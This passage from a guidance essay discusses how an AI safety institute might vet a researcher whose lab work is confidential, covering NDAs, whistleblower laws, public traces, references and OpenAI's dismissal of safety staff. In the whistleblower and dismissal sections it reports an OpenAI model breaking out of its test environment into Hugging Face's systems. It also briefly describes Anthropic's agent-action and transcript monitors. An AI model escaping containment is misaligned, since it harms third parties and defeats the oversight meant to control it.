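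Barring everyone who has signed such an agreement would also exclude many qualified candidates. Relatively few people have tested large models from the inside, and many of them learned to do it at the labs a regulator has to inspect. If OpenAI's standard form had disqualified everyone who signed it, governments would have lost many of the candidates who knew where to look for faults.

On balance, the critics are right about a clause that is still active, because a regulator needs people to believe its reports. The sensible response is to get the clause lifted before the candidate starts work. If the company refuses, that would be a good reason to keep her away from decisions about that lab, and to reject her only if the job involves little else.

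Lifting the clause does not make her fully independent. Barnes wrote that fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions, and that she had assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. She thought other pressures mattered more. NDAs forbid any criticism based on what someone saw inside a lab. Labs can also become less willing to collaborate with a critic, or can make life harder for her friends who still work there. Many researchers also prefer to be neutral experts. An outside testing group has particular reason to worry about losing a lab's goodwill, because it needs access to the lab's models.

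### Disclosure, release, recusal and sale

The easiest remedy is disclosure. If Karin tells the institute and its readers that she is not allowed to criticise her former lab, they can allow for it when they read her work. Oversight bodies should routinely ask candidates to disclose legal obligations as well as shareholdings. But disclosure does not remove the restriction, and she cannot disclose the clause if its existence is confidential.

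Of these remedies, only a written release removes the obligation. It should name each clause, including any duty to keep the agreement secret, and both sides should sign it if the original contract requires that. If the clause is mutual, Karin can ask the company to release her while remaining bound itself. She loses little by asking. Piper found that people who had left OpenAI before 2019 did not reliably receive a release email, but could reliably get one by writing to the personnel department.

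Recusal, where Karin stays out of decisions about her former lab, suits a job in which that lab is a small part of the work. A foundation with twenty applications can easily have her sit out one. A ministry that supervises three frontier labs would lose her for a third of its work, and she might still affect her former lab, because a harsh report on a rival would help it. Recusal is therefore most useful as a temporary measure while she waits for a release or a chance to sell her shares.

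Once she sells those shares, she has no financial interest in the lab's success and the company can no longer threaten that interest, but any promise not to criticise remains. Selling can take a long time. Barnes sold all her OpenAI equity in 2023 to avoid a real or perceived conflict with her work at METR. She would have sold earlier, but the company allowed sales only at intervals, and it did not let her donate the equity or give it to a colleague. Instead, in September 2021, she made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of it. If Karin held units worth $1 million and made the same pledge, her personal stake would fall to $200,000, which is still large enough to disclose.

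### Laws that override a contract

Some laws protect people who speak despite a contract, but they mainly protect reports to officials. None of the laws described here lets Karin show the institute her study to get a job.

Since 2016, US law has given people immunity under federal and state trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. The U.S. Code requires that they do so "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity also covers secrets in court filings made under seal. Karin's institute is public, so its staff might conceivably count as government officials, but she would be showing them the study to win a post, so the immunity would not apply. Grimes, in *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act*, describes a dismissed manager whose company accused her of improperly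 passing its secrets to her lawyer. The court found the immunity covered her.

The statute does not mention claims for breach of contract, so Karin should take legal advice before relying on it against an NDA. It requires employers to describe the immunity in any confidentiality contract they have signed or updated since May 2016, or to refer in the contract to a policy on reporting suspected violations. An employer that fails to give an employee this notice cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from that employee under the federal act. Karin can check her NDA for the notice in a few minutes.

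California went further with SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect on 1 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*). Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026) still listed it among the state's current laws in November, but noted that a federal task force was targeting California's AI laws. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer may not use a contract to stop "covered employees" from reporting certain dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or managers and certain colleagues. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Karin ran safety tests before releases, so she would probably have qualified while she worked at the lab, but the definition does not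 mention former employees.

The danger must also come from a risk that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticises this threshold because nobody can calculate such harm precisely in advance, and an employee who is unsure whether her concern qualifies may keep quiet. The paper also notes that any employee, covered or not, may report a suspected breach of the law to the authorities. If Karin's lab had published a materially false statement about its safety measures, she could have reported that without estimating the possible harm.

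Several groups fall outside the law. Changes to the bill removed contractors, according to the California State Assembly's analysis, although labs often use contractors to test models. Staff whose contracts are governed by the law of another state or country are not covered either. The law applies only to developers that have begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and in January 2026 LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as having publicly crossed that threshold. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for a large lab, though an employee can also sue.

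The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would cover former employees and contractors, and no contract could waive its protections. It would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or the person's own managers about breaches of federal law, security lapses, or a failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. It would also bar companies from blacklisting someone for making such a report. This matters to evaluators because a lab's poor reference could be retaliation.

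Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, illustrate the gap in present law with an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An employee who had foreseen this and warned the government might have had no protection, because the danger was not clearly illegal. Senators introduced the bill in May 2025 and offered nearly the same terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill in June 2026. Congress had passed neither by August, when Sayidali and colleagues were writing, so an evaluator should check whether the final defence act includes the amendment.

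In the European Union, a 2019 directive protects workers, including contractors and former staff, who report breaches of EU law in specified fields. The EU's AI Act extends this protection to those who report breaches of the Act itself. LawAI notes that the directive also protects family members, whom SB 53 leaves out, which would matter to a researcher whose husband works at the same lab. In Britain, DeepMind's London staff can rely on the Employment Rights Act 1996, which can cover a report of danger to just one person's health or safety. Both systems set stricter conditions for reports to anyone other than the employer or designated authorities.

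If Karin starts to describe possible lawbreaking at her old lab during the interview, the panel should stop her and suggest that she see a lawyer. US trade-secret law protects her if she reports it to a lawyer in confidence, but probably not if she tells the panel.

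## What remains on the public record

Karin cannot show the institute her study, but some of her work has probably left public traces. The most useful are safety reports, also called system cards, in which a lab describes a new model and the tests that staff ran on it before release. The institute can read these without asking Karin to reveal anything. The table shows how much each kind of trace helps establish that the work existed, that it was good, and that she did it.

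| Trace | Did the work exist? | Was it good? | Did she do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety report or system card | Yes, if it describes the work | Partly; the lab chose what to include | No, unless it names contributors |
| Contributor list | Yes, for the project as a whole | No | Shows that she took part, seldom what she did |
| Patent | Shows an idea, which the lab may never have built | Shows only that the idea was new | Yes, if it names her as an inventor |
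| Delayed paper | Yes | Yes, as far as readers can check the methods | Loosely, unless it states who did what |
| Post on a lab's research blog | Yes | Partly | Only for the people it names |
| Recorded talk | Yes, in outline | Partly | Shows that she understands the work |
| Thanks from an outside partner | Yes, for the joint project | Rarely | Shows that she helped, seldom how |
| Court filing | Yes, sometimes in detail | Rarely, since each side has an interest | Sometimes, in sworn statements |
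| Job title | No | No | Shows only that she worked there |

Contributor lists vary widely. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) grouped people by area and marked who led each part, which is far more helpful than an alphabetical list.

Most patent offices publish a patent application 18 months after the first filing, so if Karin's lab filed one on her search tool in September 2025, outsiders would not see it until March 2027. The application would be stronger evidence than a paper of who invented the tool, because US law lets a company name as inventors only people who helped conceive the idea. But patent examiners do not test whether a tool works well, and a lab that wants to keep the tool a trade secret will not apply, since a patent publishes the method.

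Internal review and embargoes can also delay papers until long after the work is done. The institute should therefore search for papers that appeared after Karin left, including any that list her under her old employer.

Posts on a lab's own blog often name only a senior person. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published a curve showing how Anthropic's models have improved at predicting text, and noted that labs rarely share such data. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, is the only person named in the byline, though many people must have trained the models. Any of them could cite the post to show that the work existed, but it would not help the institute distinguish their contributions.

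Outside partners sometimes name lab staff who helped them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), lists eleven contributors and has an acknowledgements section. Such sections are worth checking, because a partner has little reason to thank someone who did nothing. But a researcher can help a partner a great deal without being named. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives only METR as its author. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks on the assessment and interviewed roughly 15 employees. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it did not want to help other developers.

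Court filings rarely concern junior staff, but they can be detailed. A company that sues a former employee over trade secrets has to describe what she worked on, though it has a motive to make her work sound important. Essays and open-source code that Karin produced independently would show her ability directly, but not what she did at the lab.

### Job titles

Some labs give nearly all their technical employees the same title, "Member of Technical Staff". *Workday exec trades CTO title for 'member of technical staff' role* describes a technology chief who took the title when joining Anthropic. Mike Krieger, Instagram's co-founder and former technology chief, also took it after serving as Anthropic's chief product officer. Anthropic explains on its careers page that "engineers here do lots of research, and researchers do lots of engineering", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a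 similar reason in 2023.

The vague title may also be meant to make it harder for rivals to work out whom to recruit. Simplify's *What Is a Member of Technical Staff (MTS)?*, a guide for job seekers, and *Anthropic's Member of Technical Staff (MTS) Title Explained* both suggest this. The second uses the LinkedIn profile of Benjamin Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, as its example of the title.

If a founder and a new recruit can both use the title, it reveals almost nothing about seniority. A university would be wrong to read "member of staff" as a junior grade, as would a start-up that assumes everyone with the title led something. The labs still have seniority levels, as Simplify notes, but do not show them to outsiders. Visa filings with the US Department of Labor show what some people with the title earn, but the published records do not name them. The institute will learn more by asking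 Karin for her internal level, if her contract lets her give it, and asking which decisions she could make without approval.

### Building a dated timeline

The institute can learn little about Karin from a single trace, but several may support each other when arranged by date. It should first write down her employment dates and role as she gives them. It can then list the models the lab released in that period and check each safety report for a section that matches her role.

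Suppose Karin applied in August 2026 and the institute is checking her account in December. She says she worked on tests for deception, helped an outside testing group, and built a tool for searching records of model behaviour. Her NDA allows this much detail.

| Date | Public trace | Karin's account |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Her online profile shows that she joined as a Member of Technical Staff | She joined as a safety researcher |
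| May 2024 | A paper appears with her as fourth of eleven authors | She ran one of its experiments |
| February 2025 | The lab releases a model; the "Deception" section of its safety report describes six tests | She ran tests on this model from October 2024 to January 2025 |
| November 2025 | The lab releases a second model; its report has a similar section | She ran tests on this model too |
| December 2025 | An outside testing group thanks her and three colleagues for help with the second model | She answered the group's questions about deception |
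| June 2026 | Her profile shows that she left | She resigned |
| October 2026 | A post on the lab's blog mentions a tool that staff have used since summer 2025 to search records for deception | She built the tool in spring 2025 |

The dates fit, but they would also fit many other people. If 30 people worked on safety at the lab in early 2025, all of them were there when it tested the first model. Perhaps eight worked on deception. Karin is one of the eight if she has described her role truthfully, which is part of what the institute is trying to find out. The acknowledgement is better evidence because it names only four people and comes from neither Karin nor the lab.

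Karin could have read both safety reports before she applied and shaped her account to match. She could not have done this with the blog post, because she described the tool in August and the lab first mentioned it in October. She must have known about it from the inside, though she might have used the tool without writing it.

A timeline is more useful for catching false claims than for proving true ones. If Karin said she had tested a model that the lab released before she joined, the institute should ask her to explain before deciding that she lied. Labs test models months before release, often under code names, and she may have misremembered which model was which.

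Even a complete timeline leaves much unproved. The safety reports show that the lab ran tests for deception, but Karin may have designed them or only run a colleague's script. Nobody outside the lab can tell whether her tool found anything that a simple keyword search would have missed. Her unreleased study has left no public trace, so the timeline cannot show that it exists.

### Results credited to companies

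Even the work that labs publish is becoming harder to attribute to individual researchers. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, reported on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had each announced a proof of a 1979 conjecture in theoretical computer science. It credited the proofs to the two companies and named no researcher at either.

Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026) describes an early case in which OpenAI listed only "OpenAI" as the author of its paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry. After one of the blog's writers named the researchers who had prompted the model and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI asked the blog not to single out the people "at the end of the funnel", because the result was an achievement of the whole company.

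Bubeck is right that whoever typed the prompt may have contributed less than the people who trained the model. But his solution leaves an evaluator with no evidence about either group. Large physics collaborations such as ATLAS, at the CERN laboratory, list thousands of members as authors, which at least shows who belonged. OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 credited the company and also listed who worked on what, which is more informative.

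According to Computational Complexity, most publishers follow guidance that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, also supports human authorship. Several mathematicians declined to sign it because they think an AI system that produces a valid proof should sometimes count as its author. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, which reports their objection, defends the declaration's position as a political choice rather than a consequence of what the word "author" means. Even if every paper had to name a human author, an evaluator could not tell from the byline how much of the work that person did.

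Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. He posted the four-page announcement on his personal website on 20 November. He had worked with Claude, and the same day he published the full proof as 17 million lines of code that a computer can check. The proof's existence and quality are about as certain as they can be, and Alpöge has publicly taken responsibility for it. However, his name on the announcement does not show which ideas were his and which were Claude's.

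In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) argue that mathematics departments should stop treating papers alone as decisive evidence of ability. They write that a model can now produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help, and they want hiring to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examination. If they are right, a candidate with ten recent papers needs much the same scrutiny as Karin, who has one.

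### Work led by AI

AI now does much of the unpublished work too. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed tracking how much of its research and development AI performs. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, according to Anthropic (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). In February, the figure was under 1%.

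A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), explains how Anthropic arrived at the 26% figure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. Claude investigated how staff had carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude then rated it on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the level just below full autonomy, where the model does most of a task from a general instruction and a person only supervises. No task reached full autonomy, but more than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration between people and AI.

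These figures are rough, because Anthropic's own model did the rating and written records may miss thinking that a researcher never typed out. METR's assessment gives some outside support for the general picture. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica notes that the estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. A researcher who finished twice as many projects in 2026 as in 2024 may therefore owe the increase to better tools rather than greater talent.

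Suppose another candidate, from Anthropic, tells the institute, "I built our monitoring system." The public record confirms that the company has such systems. One checks the actions of AI agents before they take effect, and in August 2026 it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions, IT之家 reports. Another reviews finished work, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and sends the 50 or so most urgent to human reviewers. The candidate could mean either system or one component of either, and she could have written the code herself or told Claude what to write and checked the result.

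The last of these is a common way to work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions in which people used its coding tool, and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. People who knew more about the subject got more work out of Claude with each instruction. Someone who directed a model this way can honestly say she built the system. Directing a model well takes skill, but it is a different skill from writing software by hand, and the institute needs to know which one the candidate has.

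Mathematicians have begun to discuss how to separate the two. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) proposes that anyone judging a paper should subtract everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. Credit would then go to contributions such as choosing the problem, making a decisive observation or creating a new concept. This would be a harsh way to credit old work, since it could penalise someone who wrote code before a model could. It makes more sense for hiring, because the institute will have the same tools and wants to know what Karin would add to them. In the monitoring example, the valuable human contribution may have been deciding which 50 of the 100,000 transcripts a person should read.

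The work left to human researchers may keep shrinking. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Planning is therefore a less reliable sign of human skill than it was a year ago.

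The date of the work therefore matters a great deal. Karin built her search tool in spring 2025. If her lab was like Anthropic, where Claude led under 1% of the work even in February 2026, she or her colleagues probably led nearly all of it. The same claim about a tool from August 2026 would leave much more doubt about who led the work. But the institute should not simply reduce the credit for such a claim by 26%, because that figure is a company-wide average and Claude may have led anywhere from none to all of a given project.

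### Evidence that US immigration officers accept

Some governments already have written rules for judging researchers who have few papers. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) grants permanent residence to people of "extraordinary ability" under a category called EB-1A, and a similar standard applies to the temporary O-1A visa. *From 8 CFR 204.5* reproduces the ten EB-1A criteria, of which an applicant without a major international prize must meet at least three. Scholarly articles are only one of the ten, so in principle a researcher can qualify without publishing any.

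The agency's Policy Manual, which guides its officers, also describes evidence that suits people in industry. The table gives the parts most relevant to someone like Karin.

| Criterion | Evidence that officers may accept |
|---|---|
| Scholarly articles | A presentation at a major trade show, for people outside academia |
| High pay | For entrepreneurs, highly valued shares in a start-up |
| Prizes | Awards to a team |
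| Original contributions of major significance | Patents, commercial use of the work, letters from experts |
| A leading or critical role in a distinguished organisation | Detailed letters from people who know what the applicant did |

Bloomberg Law's *USCIS EB-1A Evidence Requirement Updates* describes what evidence can replace articles and pay, and *USCIS Issues New Guidance on EB-1 Eligibility Criteria* confirms that team awards count. Under *USCIS Provides Clarifying Guidance for O-1 Petitions*, an O-1 applicant who substitutes evidence must show that the criterion does not readily apply to the occupation, and the replacement must be of comparable significance. Karin could have trouble showing that the articles criterion does not apply, because many AI researchers do publish. An officer might decide that it fits her occupation and that she failed to meet it only because her employer stopped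 her. She would do better to rely on three other criteria.

The institute can use the list as a reminder of what to look for, but it would be a poor scoring sheet. Frontier labs pay most of their researchers very well, so high pay would hardly distinguish Karin from her colleagues. USCIS (2025) also requires "sustained national or international acclaim", which is hard to win for work that nobody outside the company has seen.

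The manual is more helpful on job titles. Under its guidance, officers should judge whether a role was critical by how the person performed in it, whatever the title, and should favour detailed letters from people with personal knowledge of the work. A letter explaining which release decisions depended on Karin's tests would therefore carry much more weight than one calling her "a valued Member of Technical Staff".

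## References from people who saw the work

The institute cannot tell from the public record whether Karin designed her lab's tests for deception or only ran a colleague's script, but her former manager probably knows. In most academic hiring, the panel can read the candidate's papers for itself, and a referee, someone who knows the candidate's work, adds an opinion. Here, the referee may be the only person who can tell the institute whether the search tool and the unreleased study were any good, so the institute should take more care than usual over whom it asks and how.

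### What referees may say

Karin's colleagues signed NDAs too, and her consent to a reference does not release them, because the secrets belong to the lab. But a referee can usually describe how much responsibility Karin had, how independently she worked, how good her judgement was and where she ranked among her peers without disclosing methods, results or unreleased plans. If a project's existence is itself secret, the referee can call it "a project" and still say who led it.

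Referees also worry about defamation. In the United States, asking about someone's past performance at work is lawful, and former employers who give job-related information have strong legal protection, according to the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Reference Checking in Federal Hiring* (2005). Many states, though not all, protect referees who honestly report facts (Walsh, Heighton and Dingens, *What should I say?*, 2023). Referees are safest when they describe work they saw themselves and leave out gossip. These protections cover honest criticism of Karin, but not disclosure of the lab's secrets.

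### Choosing referees

The best referee saw a lot of the work and has little to gain or lose from the institute's decision, but few people meet both conditions.

| Referee | What they probably saw | Interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A manager who has left the lab | Most of her work, and how she compared with colleagues, until one of them left | May be a friend or still hold shares, but no longer answers to the lab |
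| A manager still at the lab | The same, including her latest work | May want to keep her or be glad to lose her; has to follow company policy |
| A collaborator at another institution | Her part in a joint project | Shares the credit for that project |
| A former trainee | How she supervises and explains things from day to day | May still need her help or a reference from her |
| An outside testing group | How well she answered technical questions | Little stake in her career, but needs the lab's goodwill |

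The institute should start with a manager who has left. Older research gives some support for putting managers first. Pajo (1996), in *Reference Reports*, describes a 1968 study that compared 2,221 ratings of newly hired teachers, from 11 kinds of referee, with the teachers' later performance. Previous supervisors' ratings predicted performance best, with a correlation of 0.23, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect. The average across all 11 kinds was 0.13. In a 1959 study of applicants for trade jobs in the US government, acquaintances' references predicted performance about as well as supervisors' did, while applicants whose relatives praised them most did slightly worse at work. Managing a researcher is quite different from running a school, but both kinds of supervisor see the work and can compare it with other people's.

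The outside testing group is worth calling even though it saw much less of the work. In December 2025 it thanked Karin for answering questions about deception. Someone who had only run a colleague's script would have struggled to explain why the tests worked as they did, so the group's account of Karin's answers can help with the question the public record left open.

OPM's *Reference Checking*, guidance from the US government's personnel agency, recommends at least three referees and about 20 minutes on the phone with each. Because Karin would lead a team, one of her referees should be a former trainee. Most people can find three people who will praise them, so the institute should ask her to list everyone who managed her, worked closely with her or trained under her, and then pick the referees from that list. She should be able to mark anyone she has quarrelled with and explain the quarrel.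 If a candidate still works at the lab, the institute needs her permission before it calls anyone there, since her manager may not know she is looking for another job.

### A script for the call

The institute should email the questions a few days before phoning, so that the referee can check with the lab or a lawyer. OPM notes that written requests get few replies and less useful information. A caller can also follow up a vague answer. The caller should first explain that Karin has agreed to the call, that the panel will keep the answers confidential as far as the law allows, and that the panel does not want the lab's secrets. If the referee cannot answer a question without revealing one, he should say so and move on.

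1. When did you work with her, and what did you see at first hand?
2. How many people doing similar work have you known well in the past five years? Is she the best of them, in the top tenth, the top quarter, the top half or the lower half?
3. What did she start or lead? How much direction did she need, and how much of the work did AI tools do?
4. Can you describe one decision that changed because of her, leaving out technical details?
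5. What would probably have happened if she had not been there?
6. What did she do less well than other people in that group?
7. Does anything limit what you can tell us, such as a company policy or an agreement? Do you have a financial or personal interest in her success or the lab's?
8. Who else saw this work?

Question 2 starts with the size of the group because "top tenth" means little from someone who has known only six such people. Most of the choices on its scale separate good people from very good ones, because referees seldom put anyone in the lower half. Questions 4 and 5 help to distinguish Karin's contribution from her team's. The panel should not press a referee who declines to answer question 7, just as it should not press Karin.

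Suppose Karin's first manager, who left the lab in 2025, answers like this:

"I managed Karin for about eighteen months, and I've managed perhaps fifteen people in similar jobs. I'd rank her second or third among them. The team was happy with a set of tests, but she argued that one of them didn't measure what we thought it did, and she persuaded people senior to her to replace it. I'd read the same results and missed the problem, and I don't think anyone else would have caught it that month. She's slow to ask for help, and once spent three weeks on something a colleague had already solved."

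He has told the panel, without naming any model, method or result, that she understood the tests well enough to find a fault in one, that senior colleagues accepted her argument, and that he rates her near the top of a group of known size. The panel can ask the next referee whether she now asks for help sooner. If he had said only that she was brilliant and central to the lab's safety work, the panel would have had nothing to compare or follow up.

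### How well references predict performance

References predict performance weakly. Pajo combined earlier studies and found an average validity coefficient of 0.15, which rose to 0.32 after correcting for statistical problems. If scores follow a bell curve, about 55% of candidates with better-than-average references would turn out to be better than average at the job with a coefficient of 0.15, and about 60% with 0.32. If references were useless, 50% would.

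The studies Pajo reviewed covered people such as teachers, clerks and naval officers, and many were already decades old in 1996. The institute can therefore learn little about AI researchers from the exact figures, but it would be rash to expect references to work far better for them. OPM rates reference checks as better predictors than years of education or experience, but worse than tests of cognitive ability.

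Research on university admissions is somewhat closer to Karin's case. Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones (2014), in *A Meta-analysis of Letters of Recommendation in College and Graduate Admissions*, combined studies of how well letters predict grades, degree completion and research output, among other things. Letters had a weak positive relationship with several kinds of performance. The evidence is thin, since most of the paper's analyses drew on only five or six studies and the largest on 16, according to NeoAcademic's *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?* (2014), a psychologist's summary of the paper.

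Letters added little to grades and test scores, except that they helped somewhat to predict who would finish a graduate degree. Finishing depends heavily on motivation, which grades may not capture. A long research project also needs persistence, so it may be worth asking referees whether Karin finished what she started. The institute has nothing like a grade for her secret work, so even weak evidence may add more for her than for a student with a full transcript. That is an inference, since these studies did not look at people whose work was secret.

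Referees often disagree about the same person. Pajo describes a 1952 study of 2,500 references on 904 applicants for US government jobs, in which four-fifths of the correlations between referees were below 0.40. In a 1981 study of letters for graduate school, letters by one professor about different students agreed more than letters by different professors about the same student. The letters may have reflected the writer's habits more than the student. This probably also applies to research posts, where many of the letters come from the same kind of writer. It is a good reason to ask every referee about a comparison group.

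But some disagreement between referees is useful. The Conversation's *Will checking character references really help you find the best candidate* notes that one referee may have watched a candidate lead a team while another saw only her project work. Karin's manager and her trainee could therefore both be right even if they disagree about her patience.

Referees tend to be generous, especially to people they like. In an experiment by Pajo, participants read about a teacher and then rated them. Those who liked the teacher gave higher ratings. Scales with more positive than negative grades reduced the generosity compared with ordinary rating scales or free-form answers. Participants who thought they were writing a reference did not differ significantly from those who thought they were doing a performance appraisal. Referees at a lab may well be more generous than these participants, because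 working with someone for years creates much stronger loyalty than reading about a stranger.

Comparisons and criticisms may be the most informative remarks. *What aspects of letters of recommendation predict performance in medical school?* tested 76 features of 437 letters from applications to one school. Students whom a letter called "the best" among their peers, or whose letter came from an employer or supervisor, were more likely to join an honour society. Those whose letters included a comment that was not positive were more likely to finish near the bottom of the class. But only seven features were linked to performance, and chance alone would produce about four such links at the usual significance threshold. The results fit questions 2 and 6 in the script, but they are too uncertain to justify rejecting anyone over one lukewarm remark.

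Pajo found that highly structured references, with fixed questions and rating scales, consistently predicted performance better than unstructured ones. Of all the findings, this one probably applies best to researchers, because fixed questions make it harder for a referee to skip an awkward subject. Fixed questions may also be fairer to Karin. The Conversation reports that letters about women more often contain doubts, hedges and faint praise, which can lead employers to judge the women more harshly, and that this bias does not appear with a structured questionnaire.

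Specific examples can make a reference more persuasive without making it more accurate. In a 1983 experiment that Pajo describes, personnel managers were more willing to hire a candidate when the letter gave concrete examples, and a critical remark did less damage when the letter included them. A referee who tells stories well could therefore help a mediocre candidate. Each panel member should score the answers against a written scale before the panel discusses them. NeoAcademic similarly recommends turning each letter into a number and averaging it with the other evidence.

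### Company policies and agreements

Many employers will confirm only a former employee's dates and job title. QIC-WD's *Reference Checks* (2020), a summary by a research centre on the child-welfare workforce, traces this habit in the United States to the 1970s and 1980s, when people sued former employers over their references. Others sued employers who had given a reference without mentioning that the person was a safety risk. Because employers could be sued for saying too much or too little, many stopped giving references. States responded with laws that protect honest referees, but employers have been slow to start giving references again.

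If Karin's lab confirms only her dates and title, the institute learns nothing about her work. It should ask whether the lab does this for everyone, so that nobody mistakes a general policy for a hint about Karin. Her former managers can then give personal references instead of speaking for the lab. The institute might also ask the lab to give one named manager written permission to answer the scripted questions, which is a smaller request than a change of policy.

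A mutual non-disparagement clause can be more misleading, because a manager it covers can praise Karin and leave out why she left. The Merit Systems Protection Board notes a similar problem when US government agencies settle a dispute by giving a departing employee a "clean record". If Karin has a mutual clause, she can ask the company to let her referees speak freely. Until it agrees, the institute should give no weight to a lack of criticism from anyone the clause covers and look for referees outside the company.

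### Shares and friendships

A manager who left the lab two years ago may still own many of its shares. One reference will hardly affect their value, but he may be reluctant to say that the safety work he supervised was poor. The conflict of interest is greater if he and Karin plan to start a company together, or if he has invested in a company of hers. Question 7 should reveal such interests. The panel can then rely more on what he says about Karin's decisions than on his opinion of the lab's work, and can check his account with a collaborator who owns no shares.

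AI safety is a small field, and a referee who criticises Karin may find her reviewing his grant application next year. Research on ordinary workplaces suggests that referees worry more about personal conflict than about lawsuits. Walsh and colleagues asked 420 supervisors to imagine giving a reference for the employee they least liked working with. Their fear of a quarrel averaged 2.34 on a scale from 1 to 5, and their fear of legal trouble averaged 1.85. Both averages are low, but the references were imaginary, and most of these supervisors probably worked in fields less close-knit than AI safety.

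The experiment also tested the usual reassurances. The researchers randomly told some supervisors that the employee had consented, some that the law protected honest referees, and some that their answers would be confidential. Others heard a combination of these or none. No reassurance by itself made supervisors less afraid or more willing to report rude behaviour. There was weak evidence that confidentiality and legal protection worked better together. The institute should keep the script's opening because it has no downside, but shouldn't expect it to make a nervous referee frank.

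Walsh and colleagues recommend asking how someone compares with others in the same job, so question 6 is about what Karin did less well than her peers. Every referee for every candidate gets the same question, which makes answering it less like a betrayal. It also helps to include a referee who is unlikely to work with Karin again.

Some referees have reasons to mislead the panel. The Conversation notes that an employer may write a glowing reference to get rid of a poor worker, and a manager who wants to keep Karin could write her a bad one. If one referee is far more positive or negative than the rest, the panel should ask him for examples before it believes or dismisses him. If three referees are friends from the same team, they may be repeating one shared opinion.

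### Fear of dismissal

A lab's current employees may fear losing their jobs if they talk to any outsider. OpenAI gave its staff a new reason to worry in October 2026, when it dismissed two safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, and a programme manager on its safety team, Jasmine Wang.

OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the company had also found a pattern of misconduct. According to *OpenAI cuts ties with three staff over sensitive information* (Constantin, 2026), a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the researchers had given company details to an outside testing group, including some about how OpenAI builds its systems.

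The three replied on 8 October with an open letter. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that they denied leaking to the press and any foul play in their dealings with METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit its models' break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak had been the technical contact for that audit. He said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said she was told she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and that she had asked its IT staff to remove it.

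The next day OpenAI accused the three of a "significant breach of trust" and said it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). OpenAI told Forlini that they had clearly broken its rules on handling information, but did not connect the dismissals with METR or give specific reasons.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without exposing more secrets or harming the people involved, and the three researchers have an interest in clearing their names. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*, recalls that OpenAI fired two researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024, and that one of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said he had lost his job after sharing a safety document with outside researchers.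 This precedent could support either side, since OpenAI may be enforcing a consistent rule, or its staff may be unable to tell which contacts with outsiders it allows.

The dismissals affect references whichever side is right. The open letter said they had left colleagues "afraid to speak". That claim comes from interested parties, but it is easy to believe. An OpenAI employee who gets a call from the institute knows that three people lost their jobs over how they handled information, and that the company has not said publicly exactly what they did. Describing a colleague's judgement is very different from explaining how a model works, but a cautious person may refuse to do either.

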